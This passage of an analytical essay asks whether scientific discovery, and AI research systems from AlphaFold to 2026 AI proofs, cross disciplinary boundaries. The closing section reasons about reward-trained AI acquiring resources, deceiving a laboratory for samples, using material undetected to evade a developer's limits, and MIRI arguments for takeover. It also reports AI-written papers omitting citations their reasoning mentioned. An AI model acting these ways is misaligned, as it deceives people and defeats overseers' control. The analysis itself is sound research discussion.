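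Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly in *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* that science undervalues work that crosses boundaries. They studied 261,452 papers by single authors in the United States. Women's papers more often made surprising combinations of sources from different disciplines, while men's more often made surprising combinations of concepts within a field. Among equally innovative papers, women's were more disruptive but tended to appear in less prestigious journals and received less credit in later citations.

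The comparison between equally innovative papers is better evidence of bias against women than of bias against crossing fields. Testing for bias against crossing would require comparing papers that cross fields with equally good papers that don't, written by the same kinds of author. Biliotti and colleagues do show that a reward system can favour one group's typical kind of novelty, which could discourage people from crossing fields even if no reviewer objects to it.

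How much crossing helps a scientist also depends on the field. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* followed 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists for six years after their doctorates. Those who did more interdisciplinary work tended to receive more citations in physics but fewer in psychology. Unusual combinations of topics were associated with more citations in both fields. The study's explanation is that physicists share a core of theory and mathematics, which makes outside knowledge easier to absorb, while psychologists belong to competing schools and have to show which one they support. This explanation involves both the subjects and the people who judge the work, and citation data can't easily separate their effects.

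### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Some connections between fields go unnoticed because nobody has read both literatures. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one between research on Raynaud's syndrome and research on fish oil. People with the syndrome have attacks in which the small blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold, and the skin turns white. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and its platelets (the cells that form clots) clumped easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump.

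One literature linked fish oil to the thickness of blood, and another linked the thickness of blood to Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson found no paper that joined them, and suggested that fish oil might help patients. He called such links undiscovered public knowledge, because the pieces were already in print. In a controlled trial published in 1989, 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

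Swanson had no medical training and needed no laboratory to make his discovery. It is therefore among the best evidence that researchers can miss a useful connection because they have too little time to read. A system that had read both literatures would have had everything it needed to make the link.

The method has limits that more reading would not remove. Readers must be able to recognise B as the same thing in both literatures, which was not yet possible for vitamins and coenzymes in 1912. Even when A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C in the way those links suggest. Exercise raises blood pressure for a while, and high blood pressure causes strokes, but regular exercise makes strokes less likely. There can also be too many candidates to check. If A has links to 100 Bs, and each of those has links to 100 Cs, there are 10,000 chains to consider.

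### Counting the possible pairs

A simple count seems to show that most discoveries must lie between fields. If 20 fields have 1,000 ideas each, the 20,000 ideas form 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 = 199,990,000 pairs. Each field contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 of these, so 9,990,000 pairs lie within a field. The other 190 million, or about 95%, combine ideas from different fields.

That percentage depends entirely on how finely one divides the fields. The table divides the same 20,000 ideas in three ways.

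| Number of fields | Ideas in each | Pairs within a field | Pairs across fields | Share across fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9,990,000 | 190,000,000 | 95% |
| 200 | 100 | 990,000 | 199,000,000 | 99.5% |

The number of pairs doesn't show how many are useful. Most pairs of ideas from different fields, such as a theorem about prime numbers and a style of Bronze Age pottery, have nothing to do with each other. Suppose there are 20 fields with 1,000 ideas each, and one pair in 1,000 is useful within a field but only one in 100,000 across fields. Then 9,990 useful pairs, or 84%, would be within fields and 1,900 would be across them. Pairs across fields outnumber pairs within them by about 19 to 1, so most useful pairs cross fields only if a pair within a field is less than about 19 times as likely to be useful, and nobody knows the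 real ratio.

Past research also changes how many useful pairs are left to find. If specialists had already found nine tenths of those within their fields, 999 would remain there, and most of the undiscovered pairs would lie across fields. But a pair picked at random within a field would still be about ten times as likely to be useful as one picked across fields (roughly 1 in 10,000 compared with 1 in 100,000). So even when many discoveries remain for outsiders to make, any one researcher can still have better odds searching within a field.

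Patent data show that inventors have tried very few of the possible combinations of technologies. *Exploring Uncharted Territory* (Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson, 2020) describes each US patent by which of 9,864 technology classes it belongs to. That allows 2^9,864 combinations, a number with 2,970 digits, while inventors filed about 1.5 million successful patent applications between 1990 and 2000. About 8% of these patents were outliers, which differed from every existing patent by at least two classes. Outliers received 20.8 citations on average, compared with 17.0 for the rest.

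That is an advantage, but the database leaves out combinations that inventors tried and abandoned. Not all outliers came from joining distant knowledge. Kneeland and colleagues propose that inventors can also reach them by following a long path of search or by reasoning from scientific principles, and a specialist could do both.

The distance between fields can also change. Lin and colleagues give the example of Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks, which cited journals in both sociology and mathematical biophysics. That combination has become much less strange since then, partly because the paper was so successful. Some barriers between subjects may look lasting only because nobody has developed the connection yet.

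### Finding the useful pairs

Researchers have since built many programs that search for links like Swanson's, an approach known as literature-based discovery. Early tests often checked whether a program could rediscover the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, but that doesn't show how many false leads the program would produce elsewhere. A stricter test gives the program only papers published before a certain year and checks which of its suggestions appear in later ones. This test can still count a suggestion as correct just because later papers mention the two things together, or miss a good one because nobody has tried it.

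A program can do well on such tests even if very few of its suggestions are useful. Of the 190 million pairs across fields, 1,900 are useful. A program that kept 90% of the useful pairs and rejected 99% of the useless ones would keep 1,710 useful pairs and about 1.9 million useless ones, so only about one in 1,100 of its suggestions would be useful. Shi and Evans's model could usually tell a real combination from a random one, but its task was much easier because half of the combinations it had to choose between were real.

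Whether one success in 1,100 is good enough depends on how hard each suggestion is to check. If a computer can test a suggested link between two areas of mathematics in a minute, it could test 1,100 in less than a day. If each suggestion needs a clinical trial like the one for fish oil, 1,100 trials would be far too many, and someone who understands the disease would have to choose which few to run.

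## Whether AI research systems cross fields

Literature-based discovery programs only suggest links for people to check, as Swanson's method did. Newer AI systems have solved research problems outright, and some of their results are detailed enough to show where the ideas came from. Some of these systems do a single task, while others are general models trained on text from nearly every field.

### AlphaFold

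The best argument for specialised systems is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to work out that shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a contest held every two years, research teams test their methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry was off by nearly 3. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

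AlphaFold's designers drew on knowledge from other fields, but the system itself worked only on predicting protein structures and could not read a paper or plan an experiment. The designers knew from evolutionary biology that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching change in the other, so positions that change together across related species are probably close to each other. They also built a rule of geometry into the network. If A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network compares its estimates of distances three positions at a time. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

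The team combined machine learning and biology, but the system it built worked on only one problem. A system confined to one problem can therefore reach the top of its field, at least when people have already chosen the problem and brought in what the system needs from elsewhere. The research as a whole may still have needed more than one field.

OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small model related to the company's general language models. OpenAI trained it on proteins, with added information about their evolution and function.

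### A general model that designs proteins

A year later, in November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could do some of this work themselves, designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one task, GPT-6.2 had to design small proteins that would bind to five target proteins of medical interest. For one target, the model proposed how the new protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit.

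A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and found that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A, an immune signalling protein, and only one bound to the hardest target, TrkA. GPT-6.2 did better at changing proteins that already worked. It wrote 182 new versions of the binding loops of small antibody fragments, and 70% bound.

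In the first task, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates worth testing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein designer. The two tests used different sets of targets, so the gap may be weak evidence of which system is better. RFdiffusion also had the same kind of help, since it designs only the shape and another model supplies the sequence.

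General models have caught up with specialised ones on some computer tests. In one test, the task was to design a protein around a fixed fragment. An internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. According to oaoage, the general models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the problem AlphaFold was built for, and some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorised answers.

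Based on the models' written reasoning and code, OpenAI suggests that they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. This is weaker evidence of crossing fields than it sounds, because protein designers have combined those four subjects for decades, and a system that stayed within protein design would combine them too. The result is more informative about the effort needed to work in several fields. A person needs years of training to design proteins, whereas OpenAI's model can do it as well as number theory.

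### Where the tools in AI proofs came from

Mathematics offers clearer evidence because every tool used in a proof must appear in it. It is also a hard test for the crossing view, since pure mathematicians rarely need anything from chemistry or archaeology. The question is whether AI proofs use tools from one branch of mathematics in another.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves pile up. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can focus near the centre and briefly become very tall. The conjecture describes how much milder this peaking is when averaged over time. Mathematicians measure the wave's size with an exponent *p*, where a larger *p* gives more weight to the tallest peaks. The critical exponent is 2*n* / (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of dimensions, so in three dimensions it is 3.

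Harmonic analysts, who study how waves combine, had been working on the conjecture from higher exponents down. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, recounts that a method called decoupling covered exponents of 4 and above in three dimensions, and that later work extended the range down to 10/3. These methods split a wave into pieces travelling in different directions and estimate their combined size at one scale after another.

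OpenAI's proof takes a different route, which Wang explains for harmonic analysts who may never have met one of its main tools, the quaternionic Monge–Ampère equation. Roughly, the proof has three steps:

1. It adds extra, artificial coordinates to space and time, and builds from the wave a quantity that is conserved, much as the total amount of an incompressible fluid is. One part of it, μ, measures the square of the wave's height.
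2. It treats μ as an instruction for how sharply a surface must curve, and solves a Monge–Ampère equation to find that surface. Where μ is large, the surface dips to a depth of around μ^(1/(*n* − 1)).
3. It multiplies the depth by μ and adds up the result over space to get a kind of energy. Because of the conservation law, the energy at the start limits the energy later.

The critical exponent follows from the second and third steps. In three dimensions the depth is about μ^(1/2), and multiplying by μ gives μ^(3/2). Since μ is the square of the wave's height, μ^(3/2) is the height cubed, which matches *p* = 3.

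The closest precedent that Wang identifies is an inequality by Denis Serre, whose proof uses a simpler Monge–Ampère equation and the mathematics of moving mass from one place to another at the lowest cost. The conserved quantity has ancestors in mathematical physics. Wang suggests that the new method may succeed because it keeps track of how waves reinforce and cancel each other, whereas each step from one scale to the next can lose some of that information. (Wang used ChatGPT and Claude to help relate the proof to the older methods.)

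Specialists were still improving the older methods that same month. *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya* (2026) used a recent estimate from harmonic analysis in a recent method from the same field. In several dimensions, including nine, this gave the best results then known on the restriction problem, whose solution follows from local smoothing. OpenAI's proof soon improved on those results.

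This proof is a good example of crossing fields, but only if fields are defined narrowly. The wave equation and the Monge–Ampère equation are both partial differential equations, so a coarse classification would put the whole proof in one field. A finer classification would count it as crossing fields because it used tools that most people working on the problem didn't use.

### Operators without invariant subspaces

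An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a transformation maps into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in finite dimensions every complex linear transformation has one, namely the line through an eigenvector, a vector that the transformation only rescales. For decades nobody knew whether this also held in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. In December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample found by an internal Claude model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reran the computer proof and found that it passed three independent checkers. This kind of check confirms the theorem but doesn't show where the ideas came from.

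A related result from OpenAI is easier to classify. It constructs a transformation with no hyperinvariant subspace, that is, one invariant under every transformation that commutes with the original. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the construction joins many simple transformations along a dynamical system called an odometer, which works like a car's mileage counter with infinitely many digits. If a hyperinvariant subspace existed, every point of this system would have a whole number that decreased each time the odometer advanced.

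A clock with four positions shows why that is impossible. If the number fell at every step, after four steps the hand would be back at its starting position, and that position's number would have to be smaller than itself. The odometer never returns exactly to its starting point, but it preserves the overall distribution of points, which similarly rules out a steady fall.

The model used a fact about dynamical systems to settle a question about operators. Mathematicians have applied ideas from each branch to the other since the 1930s, though, so the model was using an established connection. As with the chromosome theory, people had good reason to expect a link.

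### Proofs that stayed closer to home

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was the most admired result in OpenAI's October release. The full Riemann hypothesis is that, trivial exceptions aside, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI proved the weaker claim that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

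Most of those ideas seem to have come from number theory. According to Xie's summary, the proof turns a sum over whole numbers into sums involving cube roots of 1, then applies a theory of such sums from 1977. Few people knew both parts well, but specialists in either would belong to the same research group at any university. This looks like a surprising combination of contents in an ordinary context, the pattern that Shi and Evans found in papers behind Nobel Prizes.

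OpenAI's proof of Crouzeix's conjecture is a clearer case of extending a known technique. The conjecture says that if you apply a polynomial to a matrix, the result is at most twice as large as the polynomial's greatest absolute value on a region of the complex plane determined by the matrix. In 2017 Michel Crouzeix and César Palencia proved this with 1 + √2, or about 2.41, in place of 2. Their bound was larger than 2 because one step used the triangle inequality, which is valid but can overestimate because it ignores cancellation. The AI proof starts from the same construction but measures size in a way that lets it replace that step with an exact identity. A specialist with no interest in other branches of mathematics could have looked for the same improvement.

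The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 can't yet be counted as evidence for or against AI research systems crossing fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

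In principle, someone could answer the question without reading all the code. Each statement in a Lean proof refers to the earlier results it depends on, and Lean's main library sorts results by branch of mathematics, so a program could count how often the proof uses each branch. But a proof this long probably contains most of the theory it uses, and somebody would still have to decide which branch those parts belong to.

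### A survey of 38 AI proofs

Xie's survey is broader than a few famous examples, which could give the wrong impression, as the stories about physicists in biology did. Xie examined what was new in each proof for 38 of the 372 groups of related problems in OpenAI's October release. Some proofs apply an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting, a recurring pattern that Xie illustrates with examples from 11 of the 38 groups. The table shows some of these examples that clearly join different branches.

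| Problem | Its branch | Imported tool | Where the tool came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Thompson's group *F* is amenable | Group theory | A 1983 theorem on maps without approximate fixed points | Functional analysis |
| The two-point Chowla conjecture | Number theory | A 2009 theorem on what simple circuits can detect | Computer science |
| Mahler's conjectures on volumes | Convex geometry | A 2019 method for stopping random motion | Probability |
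| Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture | Algebra | A theorem on cutting flat networks into pieces | Graph theory |

Some of the 11 stayed within one branch. For instance, the proof that settled Naimark's problem in operator algebras borrowed a construction from elsewhere in the same field. But the table alone contains four cases of distant borrowing among 38 proofs, and the odometer is another case.

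It is unclear whether that is a lot, because nobody seems to have compared it with how often mathematicians do the same. Mathematicians also borrow from other branches to prove famous results. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers, using a link between elliptic curves and a kind of highly symmetric function. The choice of problems matters too. Xie picked prominent ones, and problems usually become prominent because specialists have failed for decades to solve them with the methods of their own branch. Like the problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, they should therefore need outside tools more often than ordinary research does.

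The survey's novelty judgements are also provisional because an AI system did the first reading of each proof and, for some of the later ones, didn't run a fresh search of the literature. Xie also found that several of OpenAI's manuscripts failed to cite closely related earlier work. In one case, a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned the earlier authors six times, but the finished paper left them out. Anyone who scored AI papers by their reference lists, as the large studies of human papers do, could therefore badly misjudge how far those papers cross fields.

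A proof can also use ideas from another field that its problem doesn't require. The October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians, often with help from AI, then posted simpler and simpler versions. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages while aiming for "more elementary classical machinery". If mathematicians simplified the proof of local smoothing in the same way, the quaternions might turn out to be convenient but unnecessary. The model would still have drawn on another branch of mathematics to find the first proof, but the case would be weaker evidence that the missing piece had to come from there.

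People supplied all of these problems, which were already well known. The models chose tools from distant fields, as researchers do on an expedition or when they borrow an instrument. The models did not have to decide that a different field had better problems.

### Whether training in one domain helps in others

A model might use tools from many fields because it has read about all of them, or because learning to reason in one field makes it better at reasoning in others. Two 2025 studies tried to measure the second effect in small language models.

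Cheng and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They collected about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and tables of data. Models got better at mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on the other domains. They improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when they trained on problems of the same kind.

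Their explanation is that the first three domains are common in the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning begins. Practice in other domains can then bring out skills the models already have, but it can't add missing ones. If so, AI systems do need additional training to cross fields, and they need more of it when less has been written about the field they enter. They would need less to enter number theory than to learn a laboratory craft that people mostly pass on in person.

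Huan and colleagues studied more than 20 reasoning models to see whether gains in mathematics came with gains on other tasks. They divided each model's relative improvement on other tasks by its relative improvement in mathematics. A model that improved by 40% in mathematics and 10% on other tasks would score 0.25, and one that got worse on other tasks would score below zero. Most of the models that did well in mathematics carried little of the gain over to other tasks.

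Huan and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics in two ways and found that the method mattered a great deal for its other abilities. Reinforcement learning tended to improve those abilities as well, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often caused it to lose some of its general ability.

These are the best-controlled results on the question, because the experimenters decided what each model learned. But the models were far smaller than those behind the proofs of 2026, and the tests used questions with known answers. A model can get better at both chemistry and geometry questions without using geometry to solve a problem in chemistry. The later gains in protein design are also inconclusive, because they could come from better general reasoning or from more biology in the training data. According to oaoage, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking how mutations affect a protein's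 stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6.

### Scientists who use AI

Research done with AI covers a narrower range of topics, according to the largest study of the question, although it might be expected to spread out if AI makes it easier to cross fields. The study, an analysis of 41 million papers that James Evans (of Shi and Evans) and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026, put the fall in the range of topics at nearly 5%. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports that scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, while AI tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas.

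The likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data. Scientists who want to use it move towards those topics, and each of them gains by doing so. The range of topics across all papers can therefore narrow even while individual researchers cross into new fields. If a botanist, a geologist and an economist all take up satellite images because AI can analyse them, each has entered a new area, but the three now work on more similar things than before.

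The study also goes back to 1980, so much of the AI in it was software trained for a single task, such as classifying images. A general model that can read several literatures might have a different effect. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,106 researchers who had published work involving large language models. Those from outside AI, such as psychologists and biologists, did more interdisciplinary work after they started working with the models.

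That result is hard to interpret, because everyone in the sample had published on language models. A psychologist who does so has almost by definition combined psychology with computer science. To show that using the models leads researchers to cross fields, Xu and colleagues would need to find that these researchers also draw on a third field, such as genetics or law. Evans and colleagues' study is better evidence about science as a whole, though it too compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

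### Rating ideas that join two researchers' work

Researchers can also ask an AI system directly for ideas that join distant fields and have experts judge them. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn did this on a large scale in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*. They first built a knowledge graph, a network of 123,128 scientific concepts. Using more than 58 million papers, they linked any two concepts that appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. For each idea, they gave GPT-4 recent paper titles from two research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, usually with one concept from each person's work, and asked it to propose a joint project.

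One of the two leaders then rated the idea from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting), without knowing who the proposed partner was. In all, 110 leaders gave 4,451 ratings. The average was 2.4, and the most common rating was 1. The leaders gave 24.9% of the ideas a 4 or 5.

The knowledge graph didn't make the ideas more interesting. When it supplied pairs of concepts that a model predicted would attract many citations, 23.3% of the ideas got a high rating. Random pairs (25.2%) and paper titles alone (26.2%) did about as well. In a small comparison with people, six group leaders gave an average rating of 2.47 to ideas from seven doctoral students, who had ten minutes per idea and no internet. The leaders rated GPT-4's ideas at 2.50 and those of a newer model, GPT-5.2, at 2.58, differences too small to mean much.

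Interest fell as the distance between the two researchers' subjects grew. Gu and Krenn report a correlation of −0.223 across individual ideas, on a scale where −1 would mean that every increase in distance lowered the ranking. Squaring the correlation (0.223² ≈ 0.05) suggests that distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how individual ideas ranked. When Gu and Krenn sorted the ideas into 50 groups by distance, distance accounted for 73% of the variation between the groups' average ratings. This figure is much higher because averaging removes most of the differences between individual ideas.

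Even this small effect may have little to do with crossing fields. One of the two proposed partners rated each idea, so a more distant partner meant a project further from the rater's own work. A chemist might find a project with a historian dull because half of it is history. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers judged other people's proposals and were harsher on those close to their own expertise.

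The ratings also don't show whether the model would cross fields without being told to. For every idea, it was told to propose a "novel interdisciplinary project", even when both researchers worked at the same institute. Gu and Krenn propose having researchers outside the suggested collaboration rate the ideas, to separate distance from personal relevance.

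## Whether an AI rewarded for research success would stay in one field

A developer may want an AI system that is very good at one science and knows little about anything else. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest narrow systems could be more efficient, easier to understand and less likely to have dangerous abilities. But if the best research often depends on material from other fields, a system trained to do excellent research may be hard to keep in one field.

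### The selection argument

The argument that training will push a system out of its field has four steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever raises a system's reward.
2. Some of the highest rewards in research need material from outside the field.
3. Training therefore favours systems that use outside material.
4. A limit to one field therefore costs performance, and training will erode the limit unless the objective or the design enforces it.

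Step 1 is roughly how reinforcement learning works, but training can strengthen only behaviour that the system has tried, so rewards cannot teach a biology model to consult chemistry if it never does so during training. Training also improves only the abilities that affect the reward. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that training will remove the flaws that hurt an AI system in its main domain and leave the others. Its example is the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose belief in conspiracy theories had no effect on his chess. An AI biologist could similarly remain bad at contract law, but it would be less likely to remain bad at chemistry, because chemistry helps to answer biological questions.

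Step 2 is true as stated, because it only requires "some." OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, for instance, relied on an equation that many specialists in the problem had never used. But training responds to the average reward over many attempts, so a few high rewards may not be enough to support step 3.

Suppose a system works on 100 problems. If it always stays within its field, it solves 10, worth one point each. If it always looks outside, it solves only six. Four of these are worth one point each, and the other two are major problems, worth two points each, that it could not have solved from within its field. Training would favour staying, which earns 10 points rather than 8. But if the system can learn to look outside only for the two major problems, it solves them in addition to the original 10 and earns 14 points.

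Step 3 therefore depends on whether a system can learn when a problem needs ideas from outside its own field. A general model has a good chance of learning this, because it can try those ideas with far less effort than a human specialist can.

Papers that make new combinations can take ten years or more to gain recognition, and no developer will wait that long to score a training run. Step 3 is most plausible in mathematics, because a proof checker gives an immediate result and accepts a correct proof whichever branch its tools came from. In other fields, developers may have to rely on predicted citations or reviewers' opinions, which could train a system to follow fashion, whether that favours specialising or crossing fields.

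As for step 4, a developer could enforce the limit by changing the objective. If the objective deducted three points for using outside material, the two major problems in the example would no longer be worth solving that way. But the developer would have to detect the outside material. Reference lists may not show it, since several of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts did not cite closely related work. If a system could use such material undetected, training would still reward it for doing so.

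### What a limit might cost

The hit rates that Uzzi and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of the cost. Among papers with highly conventional references, those that also had some atypical combinations became hits 9.11 times in 100, and those without them 5.82 times. If a rule removed the atypical combinations from a system's papers and changed nothing else, the loss would be

(9.11 − 5.82) / 9.11 ≈ 0.36

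or about 36% of its hits. To make up for this, the system would have to write about 1.57 times as many papers (9.11 / 5.82). That might be a small price in mathematics, where a machine can try again cheaply, and a high one in a field where every paper needs a clinical trial.

The estimate assumes that the atypical combinations cause the extra hits. Team size and field don't explain the advantage, since Uzzi and colleagues found it among single authors, pairs and larger teams, and after adjusting for field. But more capable researchers may make more unusual combinations and also write better papers. In that case, removing the unusual references would reduce hits by less than 36%.

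The estimate also assumes that all the system's papers would otherwise have been of the most successful kind, which made up only 6.7% of papers in the 1990s. If the system's papers had the same mix as all scientific papers in that decade, the rule would lower the hit rate from about 5 to about 4 per 100 papers, a loss of 21%.

Atypical pairs of journals are also a poor measure of crossing fields, because restricting the system to one field would remove conventional outside references too. The calculation leaves out anything the system might do to compensate, such as searching its own field more thoroughly. It also counts highly cited papers rather than landmark ones, and the landmark articles in physics had no more atypical references than ordinary articles did.

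### Knowledge, problems and actions

A system could stay in one field in three different senses, and the record of science is much more informative about some than others.

| What the limit covers | How a biology system might cross it | Evidence from the record of science |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge it uses | Reading chemistry to solve a biological problem | Many important results depended on outside knowledge |
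| The problems it takes up | Leaving biology for a problem in chemistry | Some scientists flourished after moving, but moving usually lowers a paper's impact |
| The parts of the world it acts on | Acquiring money or influence to solve a biological problem | Hardly any |

Most of the evidence for porous fields is about knowledge. Reference lists show what researchers read, and a proof shows which tools it uses.

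Whether a system switches problems depends mainly on how the developer defines success. Medical papers collect far more citations than history papers, so a system rewarded for raw citations would benefit from switching from history to medicine. A system rewarded for solving a fixed list of historical problems would gain nothing by switching, although it might still work on a medical question if the answer helped solve a problem on the list. The evidence from science for expecting more movement between fields than this is modest, since most Nobel laureates work largely in one discipline and people chose the problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

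The evidence has almost no bearing on action. A biologist who reads chemistry to solve a biological problem has not gained money or influence over anyone, and counting journal pairs cannot show how a scientist would use either.

But scientists also need things they can't get by reading. Libby needed old wood from museums, Wilkins needed Signer's DNA, and Delbrück needed the Rockefeller Foundation's money. A reward for research success therefore also rewards obtaining instruments, data and cooperation. An AI could get a sample by asking for it or by deceiving the laboratory that owns it, and the experiment may turn out equally well either way. A reward that depends only on the experiment would then strengthen both methods equally.

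This is a good reason to expect a laboratory research system to learn to acquire resources, but it is weaker evidence of how far the system would go. Scientists have always depended on colleagues and funders who could refuse them, and on institutions that punish theft and fraud. Their record shows that resources help, but we can't infer from it what a system would do if it could take them without permission.

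Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a more general argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He argues that if a plan were chosen at random from all those that would achieve something far beyond present technology, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Such plans are more likely to succeed if they gather as many resources as possible and eliminate threats, and people are both a threat and made of useful atoms. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, and a system need not be self-aware or crave power to be dangerous.

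How much this matters for research depends on how closely a trained system's plans resemble random ones. Bensinger expects them to be closer to random plans than to those of brilliant humans, but concedes that some plans for hard goals are safe. The argument is also more worrying for some sciences than for others, because building new technology requires materials, equipment and people's help, while finding a proof requires little besides computing time.

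### Whether a strong research system has to be general

A developer might avoid much of this trouble by building a system that can reason only about biology. Bensinger thinks this is possible in principle but unlikely to come first. Human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution never selected them for either. The abilities it did select for happened to work for all the sciences at once. Bensinger expects that engineers will also build general reasoners before they learn to build a narrow system that can do everything a good human scientist does in one hard science.

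That is a demanding standard. AlphaFold solved a major scientific problem without meeting it, because predicting protein structures is only a small part of a biologist's work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, similarly argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the methods training finds most easily for the problems people want solved will also work on problems they would rather leave unsolved. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving applies to both. The example is convincing for tasks that differ only superficially, but biology and chemistry differ more than red and blue cars do. In the experiments with small language models, practice in one domain often did little to improve performance in another.

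Michaud and colleagues found another reason narrow training can fail. They trained small neural networks to tell whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. The hard version of the task used 16 positions. None of the 40 networks trained only on this version had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each using a different four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one.

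A likely explanation is that the networks first learned the four easy answers and then combined them, which is much simpler than handling 16 positions at once. A research system might similarly need to learn some chemistry before learning some parts of biology. But the easy tasks were components of the hard one, so the result doesn't suggest that learning biology requires learning an unrelated field such as Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text.

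Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has long questioned whether general ability must belong to a single system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues for picturing advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, rather than as a mind pursuing its own goals. In a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler treated research and development as another set of tasks to automate. Once AI can develop new services as people need them, the whole collection has general intelligence, even if none of its parts does. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler's later restatement, applies the same idea to large language models.

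In such a collection, a biology service could send a question to a chemistry service and get an answer without learning chemistry. The collection would work across fields even though each service stayed in its own, much as a team of specialists does. Drexler and Bensinger agree that narrow systems are possible but differ over whether AI development will rely on them. The protein-design work of November 2026 gives some support to both views, since it combined a general model with specialised ones.

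### Broad knowledge with limited action

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be allowed to know about every field but could only estimate probabilities. One part of it generates theories that could explain what scientists have observed. Another uses those theories to estimate how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true. If a biologist asked whether blocking an enzyme would stop a tumour growing, the system might give a probability of 0.7. It could also help design experiments in this way, but people would have to run them.

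The proposal rests on an analysis of agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues say it has three parts:

- affordances, the range of actions open to a system;
- goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others;
- intelligence, which includes knowledge and the ability to reason.

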